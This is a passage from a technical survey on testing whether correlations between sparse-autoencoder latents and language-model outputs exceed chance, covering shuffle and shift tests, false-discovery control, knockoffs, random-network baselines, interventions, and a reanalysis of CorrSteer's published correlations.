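Shuffling whole documents always pairs the first token of one document with the first token of another. If a latent and an output both fire on the first token of every document and nowhere else, their correlation is 1 in every shuffle, so the threshold is again 1. The researcher can prevent this by dropping the first tokens or by subtracting from every output its average at each position.

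### Shifting long sequences

A single long text, such as a book, has no separate documents to shuffle, so a researcher can instead shift the outputs relative to the features. This preserves the autocorrelation of both.

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, compares the central segment of one series with segments of the other at every shift from −N to N. If the series are independent and the shifted one is stationary, the unshifted association is among the m largest with probability at most m/(N + 1). With N = 19, it is therefore the largest with probability at most 1/20. This bound is looser than 1/39, even though there are 39 alignments, because neighbouring alignments are not independent. Harris shows that a process can come arbitrarily close to the 1/20 limit.

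In 1,000 simulated pairs of independent, persistent binary series, the shift test gave 10 false positives, while Fisher's exact test usually rejected independence. When the series were linked, the shift test detected the link in 869 of 1,000 simulations.

Harris's proof holds when each series consists of vectors and the association is any function of the two segments. The association can therefore be the largest of all 16.4 million correlations, and 38 additional scans give a valid 5% test of the whole scan. Shifting by one token at a time would make this test weak, because a persistent feature looks almost the same one token later. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the same difficulty in recordings of brain activity, where short series don't allow enough well-separated shifts. With steps of 1,000 tokens,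 the central segment of the running example would still have 62,000 tokens.

Many researchers use circular shifts, in which values pushed off the end of a series reappear at the beginning. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) computes all the shifts at once with a Fourier transform, but the p-value for a series of 100,000 tokens cannot be smaller than 10⁻⁵, which is far too coarse for a Bonferroni correction over 16.4 million pairs. The test is also only approximate, because shifting joins the end of the series to its beginning. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that the error is small if both series are stationary, their dependence fades over a span much shorter than the series, and changing a few values hardly affects the statistic. Random walks are not stationary, so shifting doesn't correct a scan over training checkpoints.

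### Shuffling for canonical correlations

The researcher records the top singular value in each shuffle to set a threshold for the best combinations of features and outputs. The researcher needs to whiten the data only once, because shuffling the rows of Y doesn't change the correlations among the outputs.

Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) show in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* that this works for the first canonical correlation but not for later ones. If only the first reflects a real link, the second is the largest noise value, but it is compared with the second-largest noise value in the shuffled data, which produces too many false discoveries. They fix this by removing the combinations already found and shuffling what is left.

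A similar problem arises when researchers first regress out nuisance variables, such as prompt length. With 108 prompts and 30 nuisance variables, the residuals vary in only 77 dimensions instead of 107, so chance correlations between them are about 18% larger than estimates from shuffling. Projecting the residuals onto a smaller set of exchangeable observations corrects this. The effect is negligible with 100,000 tokens and 30 nuisance variables.

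### Any false discovery, or a share of them

The thresholds so far limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery. A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further study may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

Without a correction for multiple testing, most discoveries can be false. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 latents, 100 of which respond to an experimental treatment. Testing each latent at the 5% level yields about 495 false discoveries and at most 100 true ones, so at least about 83% of the discoveries are false.

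The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the P p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position i, that is at most q × i/P. It then reports the first i. With q = 10%, the false discovery rate is at most 10% if the tests are independent. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of discoveries rises. If the running example yields 1,000 of them, the thresholds compare as follows:

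| Guarantee | Correlation threshold | Expected number of unrelated pairs beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of any false discovery | 0.0187 | 0.05 |
| 10% false discovery rate, independent tests | 0.0143 | 100 |
| 10% false discovery rate, any dependence | 0.0161 | 6 |

The procedure also works under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a smaller p-value for one unrelated pair does not make the other p-values tend to be larger. Carlson considers such assumptions implausible for sparse-autoencoder features, whose dependence is complicated. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points to the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure for arbitrary dependence. This procedure divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/P, which is 17.2 for 16.4 million pairs.

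Even when correctly controlled, the false discovery rate is an average over repeated scans. If dozens of latents share one dominant direction, most scans may have no false discoveries from that group and a few may have dozens. Carlson therefore limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, or the probability that false discoveries exceed a chosen share of all discoveries. The thresholds come from a bootstrap that preserves the dependence between tests.

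### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate in a different test, which checks whether a feature helps predict the output once all the other features are known. The researcher generates a synthetic copy of each feature without looking at the output. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A model then predicts the output from both sets. A feature that doesn't improve the prediction is as likely to receive a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one, so the number of copies that outweigh their features by some margin estimates how many such features outweigh their copies by the same margin.

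In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the labels, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The statistic W was each latent's absolute weight minus that of its copy. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less.

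Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because an informative latent can miss the threshold for lack of data. Two near-duplicate latents can also both miss it, since neither adds much once the other is known. The reported 5.4-fold separation between selected and rejected latents doesn't independently confirm the split, because it compares the same W values used to select them.

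The guarantee depends on the model of the features, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, which describes sparse activations poorly. For example, latent 26371 has the third-highest W but is active in only 5.2% of the data, with an average activation of 0.161. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative at least 41% of the time, whereas the latent is never negative and is usually exactly zero. The copies are partly built from the real activations, but the added Gaussian noise makes exact zeros practically impossible. The exchange condition therefore fails, because the zeros distinguish a latent from its copy.

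The shape of a single latent's distribution probably matters little in this experiment. At a firing rate of 5.2%, the latent fires about 213 times, and if the labels are roughly balanced, its chance association with them is approximately normally distributed.

Dependence between latents is a more serious problem, because Gaussian copies reproduce only linear relationships. Suppose sentiment depends on whether latent A fires but not on how strongly, and latent B is 1 whenever A fires and 0 otherwise. B adds no information about sentiment once A is known, so selecting it counts as a false discovery under the knockoff definition. The method would still select B, because a logistic regression that is linear in A's activation fits better with B included, and B's copy can't provide the same improvement.

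Shuffling the labels would not reveal this error, because it also removes A's effect. A better check is to generate artificial labels from a known set of latents, run the whole procedure and count the false selections. Without such a check, we can't be sure that the procedure meets its 10% target.

Knockoffs are less suitable when the output is a logit. Burns and colleagues point out that if a model's output is a deterministic function of its inputs, changing any input generally changes the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a feature adds nothing is then false from the start, so rejecting it is little evidence that the feature is important.

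### Confirmation on held-out text

A researcher can also select candidates on one part of the text and test them on another. Suppose the scan of 16.4 million pairs yields 50 candidates. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.001. On 100,000 fresh tokens, that requires a correlation above 0.0104, compared with 0.0187 for the original scan.

Splitting the existing 100,000 tokens in half is less attractive. The threshold for confirmation is 0.0147, but a pair first has to be among the top 50 in the other half, where noise alone produces about 50 correlations above 0.021. A weak link is therefore more likely to be missed during selection than in a single scan of all the tokens. For language models, it is often practical to run more text instead of splitting the data.

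Held-out text is useful mainly because it requires much less of the null model. A p-value of 0.001 depends on a less extreme part of the distribution than one of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a researcher can check it with a few thousand shuffles of each pair. Held-out text also gives correlation estimates that are free of selection bias. Chance usually inflates the correlations of pairs selected from a large scan, so they tend to shrink on new data. The held-out tokens must come from new documents, and the researcher must fix the candidates, the direction of each correlation and any clipping limits before looking at those tokens.

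Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task, and used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of interventions. They note that controlling selection errors does not test those effects. Showing that training produced a confirmed correlation also requires a comparison with untrained networks.

The features may also have been learned from the same text used to test them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient (2026)* splits the 1,200 sequences in its Pythia experiment into 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for scoring its features and 20% for the final test. Carlson likewise requires the features to be independent of the data under study and recommends autoencoders trained beforehand on other text.

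Shuffling remains valid despite such a leak if the autoencoder was trained only on activations. Under the independence null, the outputs are still exchangeable given the features, however closely the features fit that text. If training also used the outputs Y, for instance by penalizing changes in the model's predictions, the features can fit chance patterns in Y, which makes the threshold too low.

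Even if training did not use the outputs, a latent may have learned to recognize a few documents that occur in both the selection and the test data. Its correlation with an output can then be real but limited to those documents. Testing on text that the autoencoder was not trained on avoids both problems.

### When a formula is better

Before there are any data to shuffle, one can use the formulas to calculate how much text a scan needs. To detect a true correlation of 0.01 among 16.4 million pairs with 90% probability, the expected correlation must be about 7.2 standard deviations from zero, which is 5.9 for the 5% threshold plus 1.3 for the 90% probability. This requires (7.2/0.01)², or about 520,000, independent tokens. If documents have 500 tokens and within-document correlations are 0.3, the scan needs about 24 million tokens.

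Formulas also help find errors in the code. Over all possible orders of the rows, the variance of a correlation is exactly 1/(T − 1), whatever the distributions of the two variables. In the running example, shuffled correlations should therefore have a standard deviation of 0.0032. A clearly different value suggests a mistake, such as uncentred columns or a wrong token count. If the largest unshuffled correlation between thousands of late-layer latents and the model's own logits is only 0.017, about what noise would produce, the rows of the two matrices are probably misaligned.

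Shuffling becomes slow in very large scans. With a million latents, 50,257 logits and 100 million tokens, the logits alone fill about 10 terabytes at two bytes each. Even if the code skips inactive latents, 1,000 shuffles at 10¹³ operations per second take more than a day for one layer and about 70 days for 60 layers. A researcher can instead run 20 shuffles to check whether the formula predicts their maxima and, if it does, use the formula to set the threshold.

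Dobriban and Owen (2017) make a similar case in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, which is about estimating how many components in a single set of variables are real. The usual method shuffles each column separately and keeps the components whose singular values exceed those of the shuffled data. Dobriban and Owen instead set the threshold at the upper edge of a generalized Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is faster, gives the same answer every time, and avoids the huge number of shuffles needed to make false positives very rare.

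Their method addresses another weakness of shuffling columns. A very strong component raises the shuffled singular values and can hide weaker components, so they subtract each component they find before looking for the next. Dobriban (2017) had proved in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that shuffling finds large components but misses smaller ones.

A formula is also the only option for readers who have a published scan's sample size, number of features and reported correlations, but not its data.

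## Correlations that are real but do not show what the network learned

A correlation that passes a valid threshold is unlikely to be sampling noise. It may still show little about what the network learned, because a feature and an output can be correlated for reasons unrelated to training.

### Correlations from shared inputs

The independence null is almost never exactly true of a network, because its features and outputs depend on the same text. Suppose a latent and a logit each have a correlation of 0.1 with whether the text is computer code, and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is zero within code and within ordinary prose, but over all tokens it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because both tend to be higher in code. Language, topic, prompt length and position in the text can create correlations in the same way. A researcher can remove the effect of a known cause by comparing only tokens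 of the same kind, but will always miss some causes.

A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the output's variance. With 100,000 independent tokens, a scan of 16.4 million pairs would usually miss it, because the measured correlation exceeds the 5% threshold of 0.0187 in only about 0.3% of samples. With 10 million tokens, the threshold falls to 0.0019, and the same correlation is about 32 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of roughly 10⁻²¹⁹.

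As the sample grows, the threshold tends to zero while the true correlations stay the same. To illustrate, suppose the true correlations of the 16.4 million pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01:

| Independent tokens | 5% threshold for a correlation other than zero | Share of pairs beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0187 | 7% |
| 1 million | 0.0059 | 56% |
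| 10 million | 0.0019 | 85% |
| 1 billion | 0.00019 | 98.5% |

With a billion tokens, the scan would report almost every pair, so the number of discoveries would mainly reflect how much text the researcher used. Dependence between tokens only delays this, because each new document still increases the effective sample size.

### Testing against a minimum correlation

The simplest remedy is to report each correlation's size with a confidence interval. For an observed correlation of 0.01, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016 with 100,000 tokens and from 0.0094 to 0.0106 with 10 million. The larger sample makes it more certain that the correlation is small.

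To select pairs, a researcher can test whether the true correlation exceeds some minimum ρ₀ in size, instead of testing whether it differs from zero. Fisher's transformation, atanh(r), makes this easy. For Gaussian data it is approximately normal with mean atanh(ρ) and standard deviation 1/√(T − 3), whatever the true correlation ρ. A pair passes if

atanh(|r|) > atanh(ρ₀) + z/√(T − 3).

For 16.4 million pairs, z = 5.8 keeps the chance of any false discovery at 5%. With a minimum correlation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.068 for 100,000 tokens, 0.056 for a million and 0.052 for 10 million, so it approaches 0.05 instead of zero. In the illustration above, only about nine of the true correlations are larger than 0.05. With 10 million tokens, about four of them would pass this test, whereas 14 million pairs would pass the test against zero.

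The standard deviation in the formula is too small for clustered tokens and unreliable for features that rarely fire. Shuffling can't provide a better estimate because it removes all correlation, including the amount that the minimum allows. A researcher can instead repeatedly resample whole documents with replacement, recompute the correlation each time, and use the standard deviation of the results.

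The choice of minimum also needs care, because the same correlation can mean very different things for common and rare features. Suppose the output is a correctness score, the model is right half the time, and the feature is either 0 or 1. If the feature is active on a share q of the observations, a correlation r corresponds to a difference in accuracy of

0.5 · r / √(q(1 − q))

between the observations where the feature is active and the others. For r = 0.01 this is one percentage point if the feature is active half the time, but 6.5 points if it is active on 0.6% of observations. A minimum correlation of 0.05 would require a difference of 5 points from the common feature and 32 points from the rare one. For outputs of this kind it makes more sense to set the minimum as a difference in accuracy.

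### Networks with random weights

Even a large correlation can come from the text alone. A researcher can check for this by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The activations of such a network still depend on its input, even though it has learned nothing.

Correlations in an untrained network can easily exceed the pair bound. Suppose a latent is 1 when the current token is a particular word that makes up 0.1% of the text, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the logits depend only on the current token. The random weights give each logit an arbitrary value on that word. The correlation between the latent and a logit is the number of standard deviations between this value and the logit's mean, multiplied by √0.001 ≈ 0.032. A typical correlation is therefore well above the pair bound of 0.018, and more than half of the logits would pass the 5% threshold.

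Latents of this kind occur in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomized the rest. A third was the model saved before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, using a new random vector for a token each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

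They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which of several marked tokens had activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, where the random networks scored lower.

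Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring method explains part of this result. Latents that fire on a single word are the easiest to explain, and random networks have many of them. In the published examples, one latent of a random network fires on "tasks", and another on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

Heap and colleagues' measurements support the reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens generally had lower scores. The trained network had some latents that responded to many tokens and still scored well, such as one in layer 20 that fires on parts of surnames and scored 0.90. The spread increased with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones. The average score therefore does not reflect a real difference between trained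 and random networks. Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

Single-word latents are a problem for a scan even if nobody mistakes them for abstract concepts, because they correlate with any output that depends on the current word.

In a related check, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the network trained but fixes either the directions or the activation patterns of the autoencoder's latents at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a label from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using the latents to edit the model's behaviour. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder found the network's own features.

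### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), presented at ICML 2026, repeats the demonstration with a language model.

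Its example uses BERT, an early language model, with fully random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components. They then correlated every component with whether the review was positive. Many correlations were significant at the 5% level, which for 300 sentences requires a correlation of only 0.113. A classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance on sentences not used in training.

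According to the paper, the individual correlations are not expected to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 components, for example, the corrected threshold would be about 0.23. The classifier, by contrast, succeeds because a random network preserves some information about which words are in a sentence, and words such as "terrible" predict a negative review. That association is real, so the correction may not remove it, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

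The paper therefore proposes a test against random networks:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Randomize the network's weights B times and apply the same method to each version.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.

The formula is the same as for shuffled rows, but random networks replace the shuffled data. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. According to the paper, no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when all the weights are randomized. This claim is too strong, because the test at the 5% level would still accept up to 5% of random networks.

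Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how much the choice of null matters:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT | every layer far better | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | large advantage | only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | far better from the first layer on | clearly better in the final layers |

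The test measures only what the trained network adds. Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so the first two results do not mean that the other layers lack it.

In the third experiment, the random networks kept their trained embeddings. A linear regression on these embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and after the last random layer it still explained about 38%. The trained final layers outperformed the last random layer by about 25 standard deviations. Because training produced the embeddings, this comparison shows what the later layers add. Measuring how much geography the whole model learned would require randomizing the embeddings too.

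A researcher applying the test to a scan cannot compare the trained and random networks pair by pair, because the latents of an autoencoder trained on a random network have no counterparts in the trained network's autoencoder. The researcher can instead compare summary statistics, such as the share of pairs above a minimum correlation or the largest correlation for each output. But testing 1,000 outputs separately with a Bonferroni correction would require 19,999 random networks, each with its own autoencoder, whereas a single statistic for the whole scan requires only 19.

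The second difficulty is choosing the outputs. An untrained model's answers are meaningless, so its correctness score isn't a useful comparison. The researcher can instead keep the trained model's outputs and take only the features from random networks. The test then shows whether the trained network's features predict its behaviour better than features that reflect only the text.

### Correlation and intervention

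Steering or ablating a feature that passes all these tests may not change the model's behaviour. A correlation doesn't measure how the output responds to a change in the feature.

Guo and colleagues studied this gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on 11 tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared two predictions of how much an intervention would change it. The first came from a linear regression of the output on a latent's activation, which for a single latent is a rescaled correlation. The second, called the attribution, came from the model's gradient:

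α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

Here H is the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) is the output, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to H, and E is the average over prompts. The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and one backward pass computes it.

For latents chosen by a statistical selection method, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression coefficient, depending on the model. When Guo and colleagues steered the models by small amounts, the attribution predicted the typical effect to within about 0.1%, while the regression coefficient overstated it more than a hundredfold. The gradient became unreliable for large interventions and failed for most latents at five times their highest observed activation.

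For ablations, the gradient predicted the correct direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only activations at the last token of the prompt, and many latents fired only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried regressions on activations averaged over all tokens. These no longer missed most of those latents, but they still overstated the effects.

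In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the selection method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, but the broader comparison is consistent with it. On new prompts, sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task.

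They also prove that observational data can leave the effect of an intervention completely undetermined. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt and the output copies the second. The first activation then has a correlation of 1 with the output, but changing it alone has no effect. In a different network, whose output copies the first activation, the same change would have a full effect. Both networks produce the same data on every prompt, so no statistic calculated from those data can distinguish them.

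In general, natural prompts move the activations only in certain directions. If an intervention pushes them in a direction that no combination of prompts covers, adding any linear function of that direction to the output would not change the result on any observed prompt. The intervention's effect could therefore have any size and either sign.

In the experiments this condition held almost completely, partly because the groups of comparable prompts were small. A group of 11 prompts can cover at most ten directions, while a single token in GPT-2 has 768 activations. With 100,000 varied tokens, the activations at one layer could cover every direction, and the proof would no longer apply. Even then, a single correlation would be poor evidence of what the network learned. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and the output depends only on the second. The first then has a correlation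 of 0.99 with the output, but steering the first does not change the output.

Researchers can use correlations to find candidates, then use gradients or interventions to choose among them. Computing gradients requires the network's weights, which researchers who can record activations normally have.

### Marchenko–Pastur fits to weight matrices

Researchers also fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to a network's weight matrices, which is easy to confuse with its use in a scan. In a scan, the law describes chance correlations between variables recorded on T tokens. For a weight matrix W, there are no tokens, and the law describes the squared singular values W would have if its entries were independent random numbers. *SETOL* (2025) notes that the entries typically meet this condition at initialization. Squared singular values above the law's upper edge therefore suggest that training has introduced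 structure.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the attention matrices of 11 trained language models. These matrices control how a model moves information between tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix (one of the four types) were above the paper's threshold. Setting all such values to zero in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

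The count of 1,519 is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because most of it could occur without any training. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the median squared singular value, which for a square matrix puts the standard upper edge at twice that median. The true edge for a square matrix of pure noise is about 6.1 times the median. About 31% of a random matrix's singular values, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096, would exceed the lower threshold.

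The ablation shows that the large singular values matter to the model, but it would probably show this wherever the threshold was set, because those values account for 87.5% of the sum of squares in Mistral's query matrices. Singular values below the threshold can matter too, since removing 7,013 of them from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, another of the four types, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is approximate and that the values below it are not pure noise.

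Even with a correct threshold, the result would not apply to a scan of correlations between features and outputs, because the edge depends only on the shape of the weight matrix and the variance of its entries. Recording more text doesn't change it. A trained network can have many singular values above the edge and still contain a latent that is unrelated to a particular logit. The weight matrices of a randomly initialized BERT follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, yet its activations predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

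## CorrSteer's published correlations checked against the bounds

CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues' steering method, starts with a scan published in enough detail to compare with the noise levels for single pairs. A language model answers benchmark questions, and for each response the method records every latent's highest activation over the generated tokens. The only output is task success, scored 0 or 1, so each layer has one pair per latent, which gives 16,384 pairs for Gemma-2 2B and 32,768 for LLaMA-3.1 8B.

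The main version, CorrSteer-A, keeps the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer. At every generated token, it adds that latent's decoder direction, multiplied by the latent's average activation on successful responses, to the activations. CorrSteer-S uses only the best latent across all layers. CorrSteer-P starts with one latent per layer and drops those that don't improve results on validation data. Selection generally uses 27% of a benchmark, validation 3% and testing 70%. For HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests that a model should refuse, 27% is 108 prompts.

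### Noise levels for five scans

Cho and colleagues list the top latent of each layer with its correlation. The following table adds noise levels calculated from the exact t distribution, with all latents treated as independent and only positive correlations considered, because CorrSteer discards negative ones. The threshold is the level that noise exceeds in at least one layer in 5% of scans.

| Benchmark and model | Prompts | Typical maximum from noise, one layer | 5% threshold, all layers | Published maxima |
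|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma | 4,000 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.115 to 0.402 |
| GSM8K, Gemma | 1,000 | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.167 to 0.348 |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 108 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.686 to 0.779 |
| XSTest, LLaMA (layers 1–23) | about 121 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.331 to 0.455 |
| SimpleQA, LLaMA | 1,168 | 0.12 | 0.155 | 0.377 to 0.530 |

If the questions are independent, sampling noise can't explain the MMLU correlations. Rare firings can't either, because Gemma answers about 52% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy a latent that fires on a single question has a correlation of at most 0.015 with correctness. Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on sums of bounded random quantities, applies to any latent, however sparse or extreme its activations. With balanced labels and T questions, it limits the probability of a chance correlation above r to about e^(−Tr²/2). For the weakest published value,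 0.115, this limit is 3 × 10⁻¹² for a single latent and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the chance that any latent in a layer exceeds that value.

However, MMLU questions are grouped by subject, and a model may do better in some subjects than in others, so the effective sample size is probably below 4,000. It would have to fall to about 1,200 for noise alone to typically produce a maximum correlation of 0.115, and to about 90 for a maximum of 0.402.

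Gemma's HarmBench correlations are also well above the bound. The labels are again nearly balanced, since the model refuses about 46% of the requests without steering. But a high correlation is unsurprising here because the scan uses latent activations on the response itself. A refusal contains phrases such as "I cannot", and any latent that responds to such words will correlate with refusal. The correlation is already 0.692 in layer 1, where the model has done little processing beyond the words themselves. The selected latents in other layers include some labelled as first-person pronouns, forms of the verb "to be" and refusals.

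The same comparison is unreliable for LLaMA on HarmBench, where the published maxima run from 0.524 to 0.734. According to Cho and colleagues, this model had no safety training and refuses only 0.71% of the requests, so a sample of 108 prompts would contain about one refusal. Even if the sample contained four, a latent that fired on one of them and nowhere else would have a correlation of 0.49 with refusal. A Gaussian noise level of 0.38 is therefore too low for these data.

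XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts with similar wording. It has 450 prompts, so a 27% sample is about 121. In layers 1 to 23 of LLaMA, 20 of the 23 published maxima lie between 0.334 and 0.409, the range that would contain 90% of the maxima from noise. None exceeds the threshold for the whole scan. The match with noise may be partly luck, because some latents probably never fired in so small a sample. If only 5,000 latents per layer were active, the typical noise maximum would be 0.32 instead of 0.36. Still, these correlations are weak evidence that the selected latents are related to the task.

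### Nine identical correlations on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To make the set hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly.

For LLaMA, the top correlation is exactly 0.377 in nine of the 31 layers and higher in the rest. The Gaussian model can't account for this, because it gives a typical maximum of 0.12, and a correlation of 0.377 for a single pair would have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. There is also no reason for nine different latents to agree to three decimal places.

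The coincidence formula for rare events offers an explanation. Suppose the model answered seven of the 1,168 selection questions correctly, and a latent fired on one of those seven and on no other question. Its correlation with correctness is then

√[(1 − 7/1168) / (7 × (1 − 1/1168))] = 0.377.

The correlation doesn't depend on how strongly the latent activates, so if each layer has at least one latent that fires only once, on a correct answer, every layer's maximum correlation must be at least 0.377, as it is in the published list.

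About one in 167 latents that fire only once would fire on a correct answer by chance. A layer with 500 such latents, or 1.5% of its dictionary, would have a 95% chance of containing at least one that does. A p-value of 1/167 is far from significant when 32,768 latents are tested, so a correlation that appears to be 13 standard deviations from zero is no evidence of a link.

This explanation is an inference from correlations rounded to three decimals, and it depends on the sample size. A table in the paper gives 4,000 samples for SimpleQA, which would make the correlation 0.378. But the test accuracies Cho and colleagues report for Gemma on this benchmark, 3.63%, 3.73%, 3.76% and 3.80%, correspond to 110, 113, 114 and 115 correct answers out of 3,028, which is 70% of the data set. If selection had used 4,000 questions, at most 326 would have remained for testing, and accuracies could have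 differed only in steps of about 0.3 percentage points. The split of 27%, 3% and 70% is therefore much more likely.

The number of correct answers is less certain. Seven correct out of 1,168 is 0.6%, whereas the smaller Gemma model scored about 3.8%. The LLaMA model's score may be lower because it is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and may not answer in the expected form. Other small counts fit less well. If 14 answers were correct, a latent that fired on only two questions, both answered correctly, would have a correlation of 0.376. If only one answer were correct, a latent that fired on that question and six others would have a correlation of 0.377. But a latent that fired only on the correct answer would then have a correlation of 1, and the highest published value is 0.530.

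The other 22 layers have maxima between 0.380 and 0.530. These all lie within the range for a latent that fires on exactly two of the seven correct answers, whose correlation would be between 0.377 and 0.533, depending on how unequal the two activations are. This does not prove that they are coincidences too, since we don't know how often these latents fired. Two matches are also much rarer than one, since only about one in 32,000 latents that fire twice would fire on two correct answers by chance.

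The layers are not independent, because the same few questions determine the result in all of them. The selected latents in layers 13, 15 and 16 all have labels about biological classification, and those in layers 6, 7 and 31 have labels about artificial things. Each group may reflect a single question that the model happened to get right. The list may therefore reflect seven questions rather than 31 separate findings.

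Chance matches from latents that rarely fire probably matter less in Gemma's SimpleQA scan. An accuracy of 3.8% implies about 44 correct answers in the selection sample, so a latent that fires once, on a correct answer, has a correlation of only 0.15. Three firings, all on correct answers, would give 0.26, which exceeds the published 0.178 to 0.228 in the first three layers. The highest published value, 0.323, would require about five firings, all on correct answers. Even if every latent in the layer fired exactly five times, this would happen by chance in only about one layer in a thousand.

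### The shuffled-label control

Cho and colleagues repeated the MMLU selection with shuffled correctness labels and reported a maximum correlation of 0.038 in one layer and 0 in all the others. These values are smaller than chance should produce. With 16,384 independent latents and 4,000 questions, the largest positive correlation should be between 0.056 and 0.071 in 90% of layers. A maximum of 0 would mean that no latent in the layer correlated positively with the shuffled labels.

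There are several possible reasons:

- The published values may be averages over many latents or many shuffles, which would be close to zero, instead of maxima.
- The control may have tested only a few latents. A maximum of 0.038 is typical of about 85 independent latents, though this would not explain the zeros.
- A filter may have set small correlations to zero.
- The labels or activations may have been constant by mistake in most layers. The correlation is then undefined, and software often replaces an undefined value with 0.

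A larger sample of about 10,700 questions could explain the 0.038, but not the zeros. Redundancy among the latents could explain the zeros only if nearly all the latents in a layer were copies of a few. Whatever the reason, the control does not show how large the correlations from noise are in this scan.

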